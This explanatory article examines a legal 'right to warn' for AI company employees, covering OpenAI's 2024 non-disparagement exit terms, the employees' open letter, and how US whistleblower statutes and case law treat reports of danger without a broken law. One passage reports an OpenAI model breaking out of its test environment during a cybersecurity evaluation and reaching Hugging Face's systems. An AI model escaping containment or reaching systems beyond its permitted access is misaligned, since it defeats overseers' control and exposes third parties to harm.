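# A right to warn for AI employees: protecting safety warnings when no law has been broken

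## Where the demand for a right to warn came from

A right to warn is protection from retaliation for employees who report a serious risk, whether or not the conduct they report is illegal. The phrase comes from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current or former employees of AI companies published on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and two from Google DeepMind. Lawmakers have since written parts of the idea into bills and statutes. The demand grew out of a dispute, a few weeks before the letter, over what OpenAI asked departing staff to sign.

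### OpenAI's exit papers

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, writing in an email to his team that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald. OpenAI's standard exit paperwork included a promise never to criticise the company. He refused to sign it, which put at risk vested equity that he valued at roughly $1.7 million. In a forum thread started by simeon_c, he guessed that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth, but said he was unsure how to value the equity.

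Vested equity means company shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned. Staff at technology start-ups often take much of their pay in this form, and they regard it as theirs once it has vested. TechSpot later reported that stock compensation at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per worker. Because OpenAI was a private company, holders could not sell their units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets current and former staff sell.

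The journalist Kelsey Piper made the terms public on 17 May 2024. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would breach it. Departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

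A follow-up in Vox on 22 May, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. They would lose their units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. A general release is ordinarily a document in which both sides give up legal claims against each other. In two cases the termination papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. One former employee took legal advice and declined the first version. OpenAI then threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed, which would let him keep his units but leave him no way to sell them.

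Non-disparagement clauses are ordinary. A human-resources specialist told Fortune (2023) that she had never seen a release agreement without one, and that the clauses come with severance pay because companies have to pay for the signature. But OpenAI offered departing employees only the equity they had already earned in return for lifelong silence. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat to take back that equity was "egregious and unusual".

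Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. The leaked documents cast doubt on the second claim. Altman's signature was on the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity, and those papers contained the 60-day clause, though his signature does not prove that he had read it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that spelled out the condition.

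OpenAI retreated on 23 May, writing to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, CNBC reported. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses, except where they bound both sides, and promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" of past employees were released.

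The extent of the retreat depended on which email a person received. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, collected several accounts. One former employee received a plain release from the clause, while another received a weaker statement that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models, pointed out that her agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties, so the legal status of an email from the company was unclear. By 31 July OpenAI had told a group of senators that the non-disparagement provisions were void for all current and former employees, as Warren and Trahan (2024) noted in a letter to Altman.

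Kokotajlo got his equity back, and OpenAI maintains that it never took anyone's. By Vox's account, the threat still led most departing employees to sign. How much criticism it suppressed is less clear. Barnes signed, but she recalled that worry about money had never influenced her decisions. She felt more constrained by confidentiality agreements and by the laboratories' informal power, since they could become less receptive to a critic's research or make life difficult for the critic's colleagues. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that much criticism would still go unspoken without the non-disparagement clause.

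### Whistleblowers, retaliation and two kinds of contract

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it, such as a board member or a regulator. Retaliation is any penalty an employer imposes because of the report, such as dismissal or demotion. Blacklisting and loss of equity also count, and they matter particularly in the AI industry because an employer can use them against people who have already left.

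Employment in nearly all of the United States is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason or none unless a contract, a statute or a court-made exception forbids that reason. Whistleblower laws are among these exceptions. An employee who loses a job over a warning therefore has to show that the warning fits one of the exceptions, even if it was sensible or correct.

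A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to share the employer's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the employer, even criticism based entirely on public information. Kokotajlo avoided only the non-disparagement agreement. He had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined OpenAI, and after leaving he wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak". He could call OpenAI reckless, but it was unclear whether he could publish the internal evidence for saying so. Such evidence makes up most of what insiders know and outsiders don't.

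### The open letter of 4 June 2024

Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names and six stayed anonymous. Five still worked at the companies concerned: Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed openly, and four OpenAI employees, who signed anonymously. Kokotajlo told the Times that the OpenAI employees feared retaliation. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the text.

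The signatories pointed out that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signatories argued that, as long as governments do not supervise these companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements let those employees complain only to the company, which may be the one failing to act.

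The letter's central claim is that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge, made the same point to the Times. He added that employees are a line of safety defence, which is lost if they cannot speak without reprisal.

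The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles.

Under Principle 1, a company would neither make nor enforce an agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and it would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording plausibly covers excluding people from tender offers as well as cancelling the benefit, so it goes further than OpenAI's statement of 23 May.

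Under principle 2, a company would set up a verifiably anonymous process for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. A company hotline meets only part of the request, since the signatories also wanted reports to reach people outside the company. Outsiders also have difficulty judging how well a hotline works. In August 2024, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked OpenAI how many reports the hotline had received since its introduction that March, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for using it.

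Under Principle 3, companies would support "a culture of open criticism". Employees could raise risk-related concerns with the same three recipients and with the public, so long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

Principle 4, the contentious one, would commit a company not to punish current or former employees who make confidential information about a risk public after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first. Until a company has such a process, employees would remain free to go to the public. Even with these conditions, thezvi, who thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, wrote that the fourth "is asking a lot".

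The signatories did not define a "risk-related concern", and the dangers they listed range from entrenched inequality to manipulation and misinformation to human extinction, so the term could cover a great many complaints. They also did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Principle 4 permits a great deal if the employee decides, but may permit nothing if the company does. This vagueness is tolerable in an appeal to companies, but a court could not apply principles written this way.

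Another complaint, made in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, was that the group behind the letter accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. This was partly a result of the confidentiality agreements the group objected to, which make it hard to give particulars. But it left readers with little to check the accusation against. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at either his current or his former employer. He had signed because he thought any company trying to build human-level AI should give its staff this protection.

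### From company promises to legislation

The letter was a request to companies for voluntary commitments. Such commitments depend on a company's goodwill, and after the events of May, OpenAI's staff had some reason to doubt their employer's. Kokotajlo and his group told the Times that they also wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry, but the four principles include no proposed statute, no regulator with powers and no remedy for an employee whose company breaks its word.

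The legal complaint came later, from different people. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements broke federal law, among other things by requiring staff to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. This was traditional whistleblowing, because the complainants could point to a rule that they said the contracts violated. Five senators wrote to Altman that month, and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote on 1 August. A week later Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for information to judge whether Congress needed to step in.

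That September, William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had signed the June letter, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told senators that if they wanted insiders to report problems, they had to make it safe and easy, with a clear point of contact and legal protection for whistleblowing employees. He attached the letter as an appendix. Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

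### Warning without a broken law

The hard cases are those in which an employee has no evidence of imminent illegality. The employee can describe a danger but cannot name a law that anyone has broken or is about to break. They may still have excellent evidence of the danger, and the conduct may even turn out to be unlawful once a lawyer has reviewed it.

Kokotajlo told the Times that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He said he had heard that Microsoft ran the tests without approval from a safety board that the two companies had set up to review new models. Microsoft denied that the tests used any OpenAI model, though Warren and Trahan wrote two months later that it had since reversed its position. An employee who knew of the tests could have reported that somebody had skipped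 a safeguard, but would have struggled to name a statute that required it, because the board was the companies' own creation.

Saunders gave another example in his Senate testimony. For long periods, he said, OpenAI's systems had vulnerabilities through which he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. He presented this as a danger and cited no law that OpenAI had broken. Hilton described a more general problem in a statement that thezvi reprinted. OpenAI had published a detailed set of safety commitments, but commercial pressure might leave the staff who carried them out too little time to do the work properly. If the company broke such a commitment, an employee who noticed would have nobody to tell except the company.

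*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) gives a more recent example. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk in advance and told a government body. Part of the difficulty is that an employee who warns before a break-in has only a judgement about what a model might do, though there may well be a law to cite afterwards.

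A right to warn permits employees to report and protects them afterwards, but does not oblige them to speak. A duty to warn would put them at fault for staying silent. With a right to warn, the employees who knew of the Bing tests could have weighed the evidence and decided whether to report, whereas a duty would have made them answerable for keeping quiet.

An employee can also have a duty to warn without a right to warn. thezvi thought that in a true extremity an employee should break the rules and accept the punishment, and called this "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn". He meant a moral duty, which comes with no protection. He saw Kokotajlo's refusal to sign as an example, because Kokotajlo took a stand without revealing confidential information and accepted the consequences. The signatories wanted the next person in his position to be able to speak without risking most of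 a family's savings.

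## Why existing whistleblower law usually requires a broken law

The United States has no single whistleblower statute for private employees. Congress has legislated for one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time, and the states have added their own laws. A Congressional Research Service survey reviewed forty federal whistleblower laws, eleven of them passed after 1999 (Aftergood, 2013). The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* notes that most private-sector workers come under at least one law for their sector, but that tech employees have no dedicated statute. They may be able to use the Occupational Safety and Health Act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act "where appropriate".

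Most of these laws have an illegality requirement, so they protect a report only if it concerns a suspected violation of law. A reasonable belief that there was a violation is usually enough, without proof. But the employee still has to connect what she saw to a legal rule, and she can't do that if no rule covers the danger she wants to report.

### Why legislatures ask for a violation

The requirement comes partly from how these laws came about. Sayidali and colleagues trace the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to the 2008 financial crisis. In each case Congress wanted a particular body of law to work better, so it protected employees who could help. The approach goes back at least to 1778, when, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the Continental Congress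 resolved that everyone in the country's service had a duty to report "misconduct, frauds or misdemeanors" by its officers. An employee who reports a danger that no rule covers is not helping to enforce a law, so she falls outside the purpose of most of these statutes.

Requiring a violation also makes a court's job easier, because a judge can compare the conduct the employee described with the text of a statute. To decide whether an AI system was too dangerous to release, the judge would have to weigh technical evidence on which experts disagree. Employers can also tell in advance which complaints they may not punish. The advantage is smaller where an employee needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken, because the court then has to judge how well the employee reasoned from incomplete evidence, much as it would with a report of danger.

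Another reason is respect for managers' judgment. Companies take lawful risks all the time, and employees often disagree about them. If every such disagreement counted as whistleblowing, an employee who lost an internal argument could repeat it as a formal report and become hard to dismiss. The illegality requirement prevents this by leaving managers free to decide anything the law leaves open. But a legislature can protect managers' discretion without requiring a violation. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees, excludes communications about policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretion, unless the employee reasonably believes the communication reveals a violation, a serious danger or one of several other listed wrongs.

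At-will employment is another reason the law usually requires a violation, because each exception to it needs its own justification. Protecting people who report illegal conduct is easy to justify, since it makes little sense for a state to ban conduct and then let a company dismiss whoever reports it. Protecting reports about lawful conduct is harder to justify, because the legislature could have banned the conduct and has not. That objection is weaker for new industries than for old ones. When a technology is a few years old, the absence of a rule may only mean that lawmakers have not got to it yet.

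All of these reasons treat the whistleblower as someone who helps enforce existing rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, instead lists whistleblower protection with third-party evaluations and public information sharing as a way to make an opaque industry more transparent. If the aim is for the public and the government to learn what AI companies know, it matters much less whether the information shows that someone broke the law.

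### Laws that require a violation

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies and of the subsidiaries included in those companies' accounts. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of private contractors that work for public companies. To be protected, an employee must report conduct that she reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or a breach of a federal law on fraud against shareholders. Danger is not on this list, which is reproduced in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles many retaliation complaints. An engineer at Google DeepMind works for an employer the Act covers, because its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but a warning about an unsafe model would not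 qualify unless it also involved one of the listed violations.

The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who give the SEC information about a violation of securities law. It applies whether or not the employer is publicly traded, so it matters more to staff at private AI companies. The OpenAI whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about their contracts could allege such a violation, but a complaint that the company's models were dangerous would not have given them a comparable claim.

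The False Claims Act lets private citizens who know of fraud against the federal government sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*. The Act also forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents for lawful steps towards such a suit, or for other efforts to stop the fraud. It could protect someone at an AI company who found that her employer had charged an agency for safety tests it never ran, but it does not protect someone who merely thinks the tests were too easy.

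Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act is a partial exception. It protects private-sector employees who complain about health and safety at work, and they do not have to name the regulation that their employer has broken. The Act also imposes a general duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, so an employee who reports a grave hazard to staff will often be reporting a violation too. But the Act is about workers' safety, and the people most at risk from an AI model are usually its users or third parties. Section 11(c) also has one of the shortest deadlines in federal whistleblower law. An employee has 30 days to complain of retaliation, compared with three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act, according to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds.

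California matters most among the states because so many AI companies have their offices there. Its main whistleblower provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies to employers in every industry. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or a failure to comply with a local, state or federal rule or regulation. According to the text on FindLaw, current to January 2025, it also covers reports that are part of the employee's normal job and forbids retaliation against someone who the employer believes may make a report. But all of its protections for reporting are limited to information about actual or suspected violations.

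Apart from the statutes, courts in most states let an employee sue if she was dismissed for a reason that offends an important public policy of the state. California's courts require that policy to have a basis in a constitution, a statute or a regulation, so a general interest in protecting people from dangerous technology is not enough. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector of aircraft parts had objected when his employer shipped parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let his claim proceed because federal aviation safety regulations expressed the public policy he relied on. An AI researcher who objects to the release of a model that failed its tests is in a similar position, but she may have no regulation to rely on. New York's highest court refused in 1983 to recognise this kind of claim, so employees there depend on statutes.

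### Laws that protect reports of danger

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian employees of federal executive agencies, with exceptions that include the FBI and the intelligence agencies. It covers reports of a violation of law, abuse of authority, serious mismanagement or waste, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Because the statute joins these categories with "or", a danger is sufficient by itself. Courts have had to decide how serious and definite the danger must be, but they do not also require a violation. The Congressional Research Service traces this protection to the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which already protected employees who disclosed substantial dangers to health and safety.

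Employees of federal contractors and grant recipients have similar protection under 41 U.S.C. 4712, and a parallel section covers contractors of the Department of Defense and NASA. These provisions matter for AI because they reach private companies, but they don't make clear whether the danger must be related to the government's contract. Section 4712 requires mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law to be connected to a federal contract or grant, but it doesn't attach that condition to danger. Congress did attach one in the 2009 economic stimulus law, which protected reports of a danger only if the danger was "related to the implementation or use of covered funds", as the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* records. An employee could argue from this difference that section 4712 protects a report about any serious danger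 at a contractor. The company would answer that the rest of the section is about public money, so a court should read the danger category the same way.

New York changed from one approach to the other. The earlier version of section 740 of its Labor Law, set out in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, protected reports of a violation that "creates and presents a substantial and specific danger". Except in cases of health care fraud, an employee therefore needed both a violation and a danger, and a reasonable belief that a violation had occurred was not enough. In *Quirk v Emergency Housing Group* (2003), the New York Appellate Division upheld the dismissal of a claim and repeated that section 740 required proof of an actual violation. An employee who reported in good faith could lose her protection because she had misread a regulation.

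A new version of New York's whistleblower law took effect in January 2022. It protects an employee who discloses a practice that she reasonably believes either violates a law, rule or regulation or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as quoted in *Cueto, Nicole vs. Jura Pentium Inc* (New York State Courts, 2025). Ithaca College uses the same wording in a notice to staff about their rights. Of the four exceptions, the New York law is the closest to what the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted, because it covers private employers whether or not they have a government contract.

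Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, "except New York". Illinois became another exception in January 2025, when its Whistleblower Act began protecting employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

The Federal Railroad Safety Act uses simpler words, barring a railway from punishing an employee for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition", according to the text in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*. Another subsection covers reports of violations, and OSHA's *FRSA Desk Aid* (2019) also lists hazards separately from violations. The Act sets a much stricter test for refusing to work: a reasonable person would have to see an imminent danger of death or serious injury, with no time to remove it in another way. Congress evidently thought that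 a report should be easier to justify than a stoppage because it disrupts a railway less.

The railway law does not define "good faith", and the Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection* (2022) describes courts struggling with the term. A similar statute for public transport workers, reproduced in OSHA's *National Transit Systems Security Act (NTSSA)*, protects the reporting of a hazardous condition without those words.

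### A researcher whose safeguard fails

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher in San Francisco works for a private company that trains advanced AI models. Just before a release, she tests a filter meant to stop the model from helping people break into computer systems. The filter fails in 8 of 100 tests. No law sets a maximum failure rate, and the company has not promised one. She reports the result, recommends delaying the release, and loses her job.

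Suppose she made her report to a recipient the relevant law allows, and the company admits it fired her for it. The only remaining questions are whether the law covers her and whether it protects what she reported. The table leaves out SB 53, a 2025 California statute with separate protections for some staff of frontier developers.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the report must concern | Suspected violation needed? | The San Francisco researcher |
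|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of public companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and some contractors | Listed frauds, SEC rules or fraud against shareholders | Yes | Not protected |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC, whether their employer is public or private | Violations of securities law | Yes | Not protected |
| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | Fraud against the federal government | Yes | Not protected |
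| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 11(c) | Private-sector employees | Health and safety at work | Not always, but the danger must be to workers | Not protected |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violation of a statute, rule or regulation | Yes | Probably not protected |
| Dismissal against public policy (California) | Employees in California | A policy found in a constitution, statute or regulation | Usually; she needs a legal rule to rely on | Probably not protected |
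| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most civilian employees of federal executive agencies | A violation, serious mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger | No | Not covered |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of federal contractors and grantees | Much the same, with most categories tied to federal contracts, grants or funds | No | Unclear if her employer has a federal contract or grant; otherwise not covered |
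| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees in New York | A violation, or a substantial and specific danger | No | Not covered |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | Railway employees | A violation, or a hazardous condition | No | Not covered |

Her best chance in California is to find a law that the release might break. Section 1102.5 requires reasonable cause to believe there is a violation, so she does not need to be certain, and a lawyer might try a broad statute on unfair business practices. But she would have to explain why a release with this failure rate violates that statute, and her explanation would be weak because no standard specifies how good the filter must be. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* lists another possibility, section 232.5, which protects employees who disclose information about their working conditions. This seems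 even less promising, since her tests measured the product and had little to do with her working conditions.

A federal contract would strengthen her position, and several AI companies do sell their models to the US government. She would no longer have to show illegality, but she would still have to show that she reasonably believed the failures posed a substantial and specific danger. That would depend not only on the number 8 but also on what the filter is meant to prevent, whether other safeguards would catch the same requests, and how much harm a successful request could do. The company could also argue that the danger had no connection with its government contract.

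The result changes if she does the same work somewhere else, even if the model, the filter and the people at risk stay the same. At the company's New York office she could rely on section 740, and her case would depend on whether she reasonably believed in the danger. If she tested the model for a federal agency, she would face a similar test under the Whistleblower Protection Act. In San Francisco, without a federal contract, a court may never consider her belief about the danger.

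The example also assumes that the company promised nothing. Suppose it had told customers that the filter fails in at most 1 of 100 cases. If it then released the model knowing about the 8 failures, it might be deceiving them, and federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. She would have a plausible violation to report under section 1102.5. If the company had made the same claim to investors, the Dodd-Frank Act might protect her if she went to the SEC. The illegality requirement therefore protects employees least at companies that make the fewest safety commitments, and a company can reduce that protection by saying less in public while running the same risks.

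### Whether ordinary protections are insufficient

The 2024 letter's claim that ordinary protections are insufficient holds for most private employees. An AI employee in California would first consult broad statutes that protect reports of fraud, reports of other violations and complaints about danger to workers. These statutes protect a warning about danger to the public only if the danger also involves breaking some rule. A worker who loses her job over such a warning has no general federal statute to rely on, and a common-law claim would again require her to identify a rule.

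The exceptions would help with some of the cases that former OpenAI employees have described, but not all. Under New York's current law, an employee who found the security weaknesses that William Saunders described could report them as a danger to the public, if she had good grounds to think a stolen model could cause serious harm. The alleged Bing tests in India would be harder to report on that basis, because a skipped review does not show that the system was dangerous. Removing the illegality requirement would still leave some warnings unprotected, especially warnings about a poor process whose consequences nobody yet knows.

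Exceptions to the requirement of a broken law have already been tested in practice. Federal agencies have operated under one since 1978, and Congress has extended it to contractors. In its *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds includes reports of a substantial and specific danger among the disclosures that a good law should protect. A legislature that wanted to cover AI employees could take the wording from existing statutes.

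It is less certain how far this experience applies to AI companies. Government agencies answer to the public and contractors spend public money, so lawmakers have a reason to limit their managers' freedom. That reason does not apply to every private company. Railways are private, but their hazards are often visible and physical, such as a damaged track. New York's rule is a better comparison because it covers private employers in general, which shows that a state can drop the illegality requirement for ordinary companies. But the rule has existed only since 2022, and a few years of cases are not enough to tell how courts would handle a dispute over the risks of an unreleased AI model.

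The federal record also suggests that a broad definition of a protected report may not be enough to get employees to speak up. When Congress debated the Whistleblower Protection Act in 1989, Senator Carl Levin cited surveys from 1980 and 1983, after the broad 1978 definition became law. They found that 70% of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. The share who stayed silent because they feared reprisal rose from 20% in 1980 to 37% in 1983. These figures are not specific to reports of danger, but they persuaded Levin that the law needed better enforcement. The 1989 Act made it easier for employees to prove retaliation and let them take their own cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes.

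## What counts as a danger worth protecting, and how sure the employee must be

A law that protects warnings about lawful conduct still has to exclude some complaints, or any quarrel over a product could become a protected report. Legislatures have used two tests. One covers how severe and likely the harm is and how soon it might come. The other covers whether the employee really believed her warning and whether the facts available to her could support it. The San Francisco researcher whose filter failed in 8 of 100 tests would have to pass both legal tests, even in a state that didn't require her to name a broken law.

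### From any concern to a count of deaths

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses the broadest threshold, a "risk-related concern", with no minimum for how likely or severe the harm must be. It notes that AI companies, governments and other experts have acknowledged the risks it lists, so an employee who raised one of them would not be inventing it. This threshold suits a promise not to punish criticism, because criticism can consist entirely of opinion and public facts. It suits a statute less well, because an employee can phrase almost any grievance about an AI product as a concern about risk.

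*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, goes nearly as far and proposes an ideal law that would let employees report all reasonable risks. A 2025 Colorado bill, which the institute quotes elsewhere, is a little narrower and requires "a substantial risk to public safety or security". An employee might meet that standard by showing that a company tests all its models carelessly. Federal, New York and Illinois law use the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which would also require her to say what harm the carelessness is likely to cause.

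California's SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An employee therefore has to forecast casualties before she can know whether the law protects her. The thresholds also exclude harms that build up one person at a time. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the hypothetical example of an employee who disclosed that some AI models draw users into emotional attachments and contribute to psychotic episodes. Those harms would probably fall short of a catastrophe under SB 53, but they would count as a substantial and specific danger to public health. Neither standard fits biased hiring software, though an employee could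 often report that as a breach of discrimination law.

Sayidali and colleagues call the federal wording considerably broader than California's, and point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Two of them, Ganz and Koch (2026), say much the same in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for lawmakers. They recommend New York's wording and treat a casualty figure as second best. They also advise against listing the ways a catastrophe could happen, since an employee may discover a danger that isn't on the list.

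A different proposal would protect employees who reasonably believe that disclosure would lower the chance of a catastrophe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for how the US government might run the development of AI that matches people in every kind of thinking, suggests broadening the danger category in federal contractor law to include such a belief, and credits the idea to a paper by H. Wu. Suppose two engineers know that a model's access controls are faulty. One puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 1,000, but both think a repair would halve it. The proposal would protect both, because they agree that someone should hear about the fault even though their estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold.

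The proposal sets no minimum reduction in risk. Almost any accurate safety report lowers the chance of a catastrophe by some tiny amount, so nearly every report would qualify. A legislature could require a meaningful reduction, but then judges would again have to estimate probabilities. The proposal would also be a poor replacement for the existing wording, because an employee who knew of a serious danger to a few people would lose her protection.

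### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

Much of the case law comes from disputes between US agencies and their staff. On 20 November 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a Washington Post reporter that her force had too few officers, and on 2 December she raised the same worries with a congressional staffer. The Department of the Interior removed her the following July. The Merit Systems Protection Board rejected her whistleblower claim because it saw the matter as a policy question on which reasonable people could differ.

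In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the Board had wrongly judged a report of danger by the test for "gross mismanagement", which protects a report only if reasonable people could not debate that the manager was wrong. The statute lists danger separately, and a policy can endanger the public even if its merits are debatable. This part of the ruling is especially useful to AI employees, because hardly any warning about an advanced model would qualify if the danger had to be beyond reasonable dispute.

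The court then named three factors: how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and what its consequences would be. Likelihood and timing help determine whether the danger is specific, and the consequences help determine whether it is substantial. The court took two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complains in general terms that the agency does too little for the environment is not.

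When the case came back two years later as *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied these factors to individual remarks in the Post's article. Chambers had said that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this remark because traffic accidents are a serious danger, they had already increased, and Chambers had named a precise cause. It held that the law did not protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, although she argued that a lack of money had caused the shortage of officers.

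Even specialists disagreed about which remarks the law protected. Of the two Board members who had considered the article, one would have protected two of the three remarks behind the disputed charge, and the other none. Chambers waited more than six years after the interview for the court's answer. The court then sent the case back to the Board again, partly so the Board could decide whether the agency would have removed her anyway.

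Courts say they weigh how soon a harm is expected. The 2008 opinion treats a harm expected soon as a much stronger reason for protection than one expected in the distant future, but it sets no deadline. However, it also repeats an older holding that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" earns no protection. In 2010 the court reviewed earlier cases and found that employees had won with evidence of past harm or with detailed circumstances that made harm likely in the reasonably foreseeable future. An AI employee could therefore report what may go wrong after a release next month, but she would have far more trouble with a danger she expects from models ten years away.

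Warnings about speculative dangers are the least likely to be protected. The court would deny protection where harm could follow only under "speculative or improbable conditions", and the Board had earlier excluded any "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing. But a warning is not speculative merely because nobody has been hurt yet. In one case the court cites, an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to put people without suitable education and experience in charge of safety. The court had let her claim go ahead because she described the risks in detail. In another case, a designer of body armour reported that real mines far exceeded the threat he had been told to design for. Neither employee had to wait for an accident, because each could explain how a specific decision could lead to harm of a specific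 kind.

### Small chances of large disasters

Suppose one employee reports a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, and another a 1 in 2 chance of 20 deaths. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the same expected toll:

1/1,000 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths

1/2 × 20 = 10 expected deaths

A court that follows *Chambers* considers likelihood when deciding whether the danger is specific and the death toll when deciding whether it is substantial, rather than multiplying the two. The report of 20 likely deaths should pass easily. On a literal reading, the report of 10,000 unlikely deaths may fail because the deaths are improbable, however many there would be. Under California's figures, 20 deaths are too few, however likely, while 10,000 are more than enough, provided that a 1 in 1,000 chance is a "material" risk. So the federal wording is broader for smaller harms, as Sayidali and colleagues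 say, but it may be narrower for improbable catastrophes.

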